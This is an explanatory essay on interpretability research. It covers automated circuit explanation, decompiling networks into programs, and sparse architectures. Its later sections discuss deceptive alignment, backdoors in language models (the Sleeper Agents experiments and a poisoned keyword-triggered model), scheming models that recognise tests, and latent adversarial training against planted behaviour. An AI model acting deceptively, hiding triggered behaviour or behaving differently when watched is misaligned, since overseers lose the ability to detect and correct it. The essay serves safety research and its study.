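Since 2023, researchers have automated much of the work on circuits, starting with the search for the circuit. ACDC removes the connections in a model that don't matter to the behaviour, and later methods save time by estimating each connection's importance. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic's researchers presented in 2025, replaces parts of a language model with a more readable substitute and maps how its features affect one another on a particular prompt. These methods can handle much larger models than people could by hand. However, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) point out that once a circuit is found, people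 still have to explain it, mostly by hand.

Khan and colleagues gave that work to AI agents. An agent observes one component of a circuit, proposes what it does, writes code to test the proposal, and tries again if the test refutes it. On 84 small circuits with known answers, the best agents chose the correct role from five options for 79% of components and correctly described 83% of the overall tasks. Their detailed descriptions of components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models' proposals usually fitted the observations, and more of their failures came from incomplete tests, code that didn't run, or questions the agent never settled.

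This reverses Casper's view of which step is hard. But the circuits came from human-written programs and had fewer than two components on average, so it was easy to propose a plausible explanation. In a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, however, the best agent correctly explained eight of ten components of a circuit for adding three numbers.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, give another reason to think testing is harder than Casper supposed. Their agent did about as well as human experts on six published circuit analyses, but it had apparently memorised at least one of them. The experts were also sometimes wrong. They had described one attention head as attending to the previous word or piece of text, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary examples, the head attended most to that position in only 42% of them.

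### Recovering code from weights

EIS V is out of date on code. Casper wrote in 2023 that language models had had limited success at translating between programming languages. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If proposing an explanation means writing a program, researchers can now use AI models that are very capable at programming to propose explanations.

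Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used Claude Sonnet 4 in this way. They showed it an attention head's attention patterns on various sentences and asked for Python programs that would reproduce them. The programs covered 1,664 heads in four models and cost about $150 in total. To score a program, they compared its attention to each word with the head's, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its attention 0.8 and 0.2 between two words and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for the larger Llama-3B.

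Hayes and colleagues also replaced the heads' own attention with the programs. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by as little as 16% on average. Casper had asked for this kind of automation, and it works on models that weren't designed as toys. But it explains less than the scores suggest. A program specifies only where a head attends, and the original weights still determine what information the head takes from there. In one model, TinyLlama, switching heads off did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. And for 99.9% of TinyLlama's heads, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head, which suggests that Claude had produced a useful set of common patterns more than an explanation of each head.

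A stricter approach is to translate the entire network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer can be rewritten as a program in a variant of RASP, a language designed to describe transformers, under a simplifying assumption about how the transformer rescales its activations. But the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers, and a first layer with 12 attention heads already produces 27 variables. Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program and accept the result if it gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

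The method often produced a short, readable program, such as one that counts brackets, when a small transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training. It failed on transformers that didn't. Huang and colleagues suspect that these models work in a more tangled way that isn't much like a program. This fits the outcome of Casper's second challenge, and suggests that the chance of recovering a program depends on what the network learned as well as on the quality of the search.

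In November 2026, several groups gave language models only a network's weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) calls this "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation". It worked very well for networks whose weights encoded a program. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to turn the network back into Python without running it. Both models' programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

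Networks that had learned through ordinary training were much harder for Astra to explain. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play Whac-A-Mole. Astra recovered the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. It had mostly extracted the positions of objects from the first layer, which a simple heatmap also shows. The researchers also gave Astra two small language models, one of which they had poisoned during training so that a certain keyword made it write gibberish. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs but never found the keyword. That warning would be useful to an engineer, who would still not know what the model does or when.

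Recovering programs from weights has advanced much less than writing them. Some researchers now want to automate interpretability without recovering a program. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, with the information passing through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. If this works, Casper was wrong to think that automating mechanistic explanations was the only way to make such research practical. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez prefers an agent that states hypotheses and tests them. His concern is that an assistant that learns to predict well might give explanations that sound correct but don't help an expert catch the model's mistakes.

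## Models built to be understood, and methods that attack models

Researchers could train networks that are easier to explain instead of automating the search for explanations. In EIS V, Casper complains that the safety community does little of this work, called intrinsic interpretability, even though it combines well with post hoc analysis. A team could train a simpler model and then look for circuits in it, which should be easier than searching an ordinary one. Many of the techniques are simple. He lists modular architectures, pruning, adversarial training, and regularisation, which penalises complexity during training.

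Casper suggests that the community may have neglected all this because it carried on with whatever its founders happened to study, because it is small, or because no benchmarks reward people for making models interpretable. He says that combining intrinsic and post hoc methods "almost always works well", but cites no study to support this.

He was more careful when he spoke to Filan, admitting that intrinsic methods usually reduce performance somewhat. An image classifier, for example, usually does a bit worse on ordinary photographs after adversarial training. He hoped researchers could find combinations of methods that lose little performance, and was surprised how few had tried. Filan brought up Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which use computation to find their own structure tend to beat methods that rely on structure imposed by people. This is a serious objection, because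 a company has little reason to deploy a model that is easy to understand but much worse than its rivals.

### Softmax linear units

EIS V names one exception from within the community, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, which turns a neuron's weighted sum of inputs into its activation. Neurons normally do this independently, but SoLU makes the neurons in a layer compete. If their sums are x₁ to xₙ, then neuron i has the activation

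SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

With four neurons, the sums (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron is almost unchanged. The sums (1, 1, 1, 1) shrink to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This creates an incentive to put each feature on a single neuron.

In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest model. On its own, SoLU made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. An extra normalisation step restored performance, but Elhage and colleagues suspect it did so partly by letting superposition back in. The step removes differences in the overall size of a layer's activations, so it turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1). Features that SoLU had shrunk can therefore return to full strength and may be even harder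 to interpret than before.

Casper thinks the SoLU paper includes too little discussion of earlier work on competition between neurons, or lateral inhibition, and makes the technique look more novel than it is. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, already used a form of lateral inhibition. When Filan pointed out that the paper uses that term, Casper said its authors probably knew the earlier work. He was more worried that others in the community would hear about SoLU and miss the alternatives.

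Elhage and colleagues had also made a large part of Casper's argument eight months before he did. They argued that researchers should choose architectures that are easier to reverse engineer, since they design the networks they study. So at least one leading team had seen the opportunity and tried it, but had run into superposition. Anthropic's researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders, a post hoc method.

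### Weight-sparse transformers

In a more ambitious attempt at OpenAI, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

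Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well, freezing the rest of the model at its average activations. These circuits were sufficient and necessary for the tasks, and about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the answer to the end of the text.

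Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so longer text weakens the signal. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens averages 0.2, but with 100 tokens the average falls to 0.02, below the 0.1 of a flat list with one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would fool the model, and long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. By Casper's engineering standard this is a real success. It also supports his view that the two kinds of method combine well, since the team trained a model to be sparse and then used post hoc pruning on it.

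Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making the models larger improves the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. They chose the three circuits they explained by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. In EIS VI, Casper criticises both choosing simple examples and relying on manual work.

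Sparse models might still help people understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In a preliminary test on small models, they changed the sparse model's signal from "double quotation mark" to "single" and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

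### Other designs

Barez and colleagues describe three further approaches in their survey:

- **Sparse attention.** Training pushes each attention head to attend to only a few tokens. Researchers can do this to a language model that someone has already trained, and its performance stays close to the original.
- **Mixtures of linear transforms.** A set of simple operations, such as rotating a vector, replaces part of the network. Researchers can then study what the network does to its activations as well as what they represent, though the matrices involved are complex to analyse.
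- **Kolmogorov–Arnold networks.** Each connection has a curve that the network learns, instead of a single weight. Researchers can plot the curves and sometimes read off a formula, and have rediscovered known physical equations this way. Training is expensive, and nobody has convincingly shown that the design works at the scale of large language models.

Barez and colleagues mention no leading model that uses these designs, SoLU or sparse weights. Sparse attention fits Casper's argument best, because it reduces performance only slightly and makes circuits easier to trace afterwards. Cammarata's results with an improved image model also suggest that some gains require little sacrifice. But Casper's "almost always" is too optimistic, because SoLU hid some features while clarifying others, and sparse weights are far too expensive for the models that matter most.

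### Deceptive alignment and trojans

EIS V also claims that detecting and fixing deceptive alignment is "an almost identical technical problem" to detecting and fixing trojans. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the concept of deceptive alignment in 2019. They described a model that has aims extending beyond the current round of training, understands that training is selecting it for something else, and expects training to change it if it acts on those aims. It therefore behaves well until the threat of being changed has passed. A trojan doesn't require the model to have aims. For example, someone might add a smiley face to a few training photographs and label them "bullfrog", so that the model learns to classify any image with the smiley face as a bullfrog.

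In *EIS VIII*, Casper argues that a model's aims matter less once an engineer has to debug a faulty model. Whatever the model's aims, a trigger that is hard to find sets off the bad behaviour, and the network probably contains much machinery for producing it. In an example he borrows from Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, an extremely large number. Testers can't show the model those factors because they don't know them, but some part of the network must detect them, and researchers might be able to find that part.

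However, Filan mentioned a theoretical result that someone can plant a trojan in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as a difficult problem in graph theory, even for a person who can read every weight.

Charlie Steiner objected in the comments on EIS V that deception is a fuzzier category than trojans, because whether a model is deceptive depends partly on how it reasons, and its behaviour need not change sharply. Casper asked for a counterexample, and Steiner came close to providing one in the comments on EIS VIII. He imagined an AI that cares about the impression it makes on people. It helps them when that makes a good impression and harms them when harm works better, with no sudden switch between the two. Casper agreed that a gradual betrayal was different from the trojans people had studied, and added this to his post.

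Steiner also doubted that methods for finding trojans would carry over to deception. Someone looking for a trojan's trigger can start from a known wrong output, such as "bullfrog", but may not know what deception would look like. Other methods rely on poisoned data having unusual statistics, whereas deception would come from the model's normal reasoning. Casper agreed that crude trojans might be easy to catch with methods that don't work for other hidden flaws. His summary of the sequence calls the two problems "very similar (but not entirely equivalent)", which is more accurate than "almost identical".

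### Experiments with planted behaviour

Hubinger, who helped define deceptive alignment, later studied a stand-in for it. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiments, he and his colleagues at Anthropic trained hidden bad behaviour into language models and then tried to remove it. Adversarial training often failed and sometimes made the hidden behaviour more robust, as Hubinger discussed in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

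Detecting planted behaviour has gone better, and according to Barez and colleagues, probes have become a standard tool for identifying it from a model's activations. Finding the trigger for that behaviour is a separate problem, and GPT-6 Astra failed to find it in the test by Goworek and colleagues.

These results are weaker evidence about deception that nobody planted. Researchers who plant a behaviour know what it is, so they can produce examples of it and check whether a method works. In AXRP episode 39 (2024), Hubinger explained that "Sleeper Agents" was about what happens once a dangerous behaviour exists, and that other experiments would have to study the circumstances in which one emerges. A probe that catches planted behaviour might miss deception that developed gradually and left different traces in the network.

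The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were built for ordinary use, not to covertly pursue misaligned goals. The training greatly reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. The models also sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would behave outside tests.

### What adversarial examples reveal

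Casper's own remedy for hidden failures draws on research into attacking models. In EIS IX, he argues that networks which resist attacks tend to be easier to interpret, and vice versa. For example, Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made it much easier to produce recognisable pictures of what a network's internal parts respond to. They did not use the pictures for an engineering task.

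Casper also argues that adversarial examples reveal what a network has learned. A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that such changes can be meaningful. They altered photographs until a network misclassified them, then labeled each one with the class the network saw. A photograph of a dog that the network took for a cat, for example, was labeled "cat". Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on these images did surprisingly well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the changes must have contained real information about the labeled classes.

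Casper concludes that networks rely on useful features that people can't see, which is a problem for any method that depends on human intuition. Filan was less sure, because a pattern in mathematics can look random until someone finds a proof that explains it, and strange features might become intuitive in the same way. Casper thought people might be able to describe these features in new terms, but expected this to take a lot of automation.

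Some attacks are easy for people to understand. Filan described an adversary that researchers had trained to beat the best Go-playing models. It is weak in general, and he thought a beginner could beat it after a day or two of lessons. But a decent player can study its games and copy its strategy, which suggests that people learned something real from the attack about the models it beat.

### The trojan benchmark

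Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used trojans to test interpretability tools. They planted 12 in an image classifier and measured how well various tools could reveal the triggers. There were three types:

| Type of trigger | Example | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch on the image | A smiley face makes the model see a bullfrog | 95.8% |
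| A change of style | A piggy bank with the texture of jellybeans becomes a ruler | 96.0% |
| An ordinary object | A fork makes the model see a cicada | 30.8% |

The ordinary objects worked less often but are the most realistic, since any classifier can pick up such associations from its training data.

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight important pixels. Even when given images that contained the trigger, most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Seven feature synthesis tools did better. These create new inputs that produce a chosen output, so they can find a trigger that is missing from the user's data. An attack that Casper had helped develop performed best of the seven on average.

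Casper told Filan that the synthesis tools ranged from not useful at all to useful almost half the time, and that none convincingly recovered the style triggers. Filan wondered whether the test suited the tools. A tool that searches for images the model will classify as a dog is more likely to produce a dog than a rare trigger. The benchmark also left out reverse engineering, so it doesn't show whether attacks are better than circuits research at finding trojans.

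### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training can't help with the RSA-2048 example, because developers don't have the input that triggers the bad behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) discusses changing the model's internal activations instead of its input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on all the training data and would rise to 5 if the factors appeared. Without knowing the factors, developers can search for a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, such as raising that neuron to 5, and then train the model to behave well anyway.

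Let h(x) be a layer's activations for the input x, g the rest of the network, and y the output the developers want. In its simplest form, the method chooses the network's weights to minimise the average of

max L(g(h(x) + δ), y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L measures how bad the output is, and ε limits the size of the change. With ε = 3, the search could not raise the neuron from 0 to 5. A much larger limit would allow internal states that no real input could produce, and training on them might make the model lose useful abilities.

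In EIS VIII, Casper wrote that researchers should have started using this method on large language models "yesterday". Filan pointed out that almost any action is right in some situation, so a change to the activations might make the model act as if it had a good reason to do something that usually looks bad. Developers may need to understand the change before they can train against it. Casper replied that the method depends on developers being able to recognise bad behaviour. If they can, they could also filter the model's outputs, but he thought having people check everything would be too slow.

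Casper later co-wrote *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), which tests the method on five language models that had been made to give harmful answers when prompted with certain keywords. The researchers acted as if they didn't know the keywords and had only a vague idea of the answers, which they represented with a separate set of harmful text. Training the models to prefer harmless answers did not reliably remove the planted behaviour, and in one case strengthened it. The training worked much better in all five models when the researchers also changed the activations to provoke harmful answers.

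This is good evidence for the method Casper had called neglected, since it worked without the triggers. But the researchers still needed a rough idea of the bad behaviour, which Steiner thought people might lack in a case of real deception.

In a later talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper applied the same idea to safety tests. He suggested that developers could make small changes to a model's activations or weights during testing, to see whether it stays safe under more strain than it should face in normal use. Engineers may similarly design a building to hold five times its maximum expected load.
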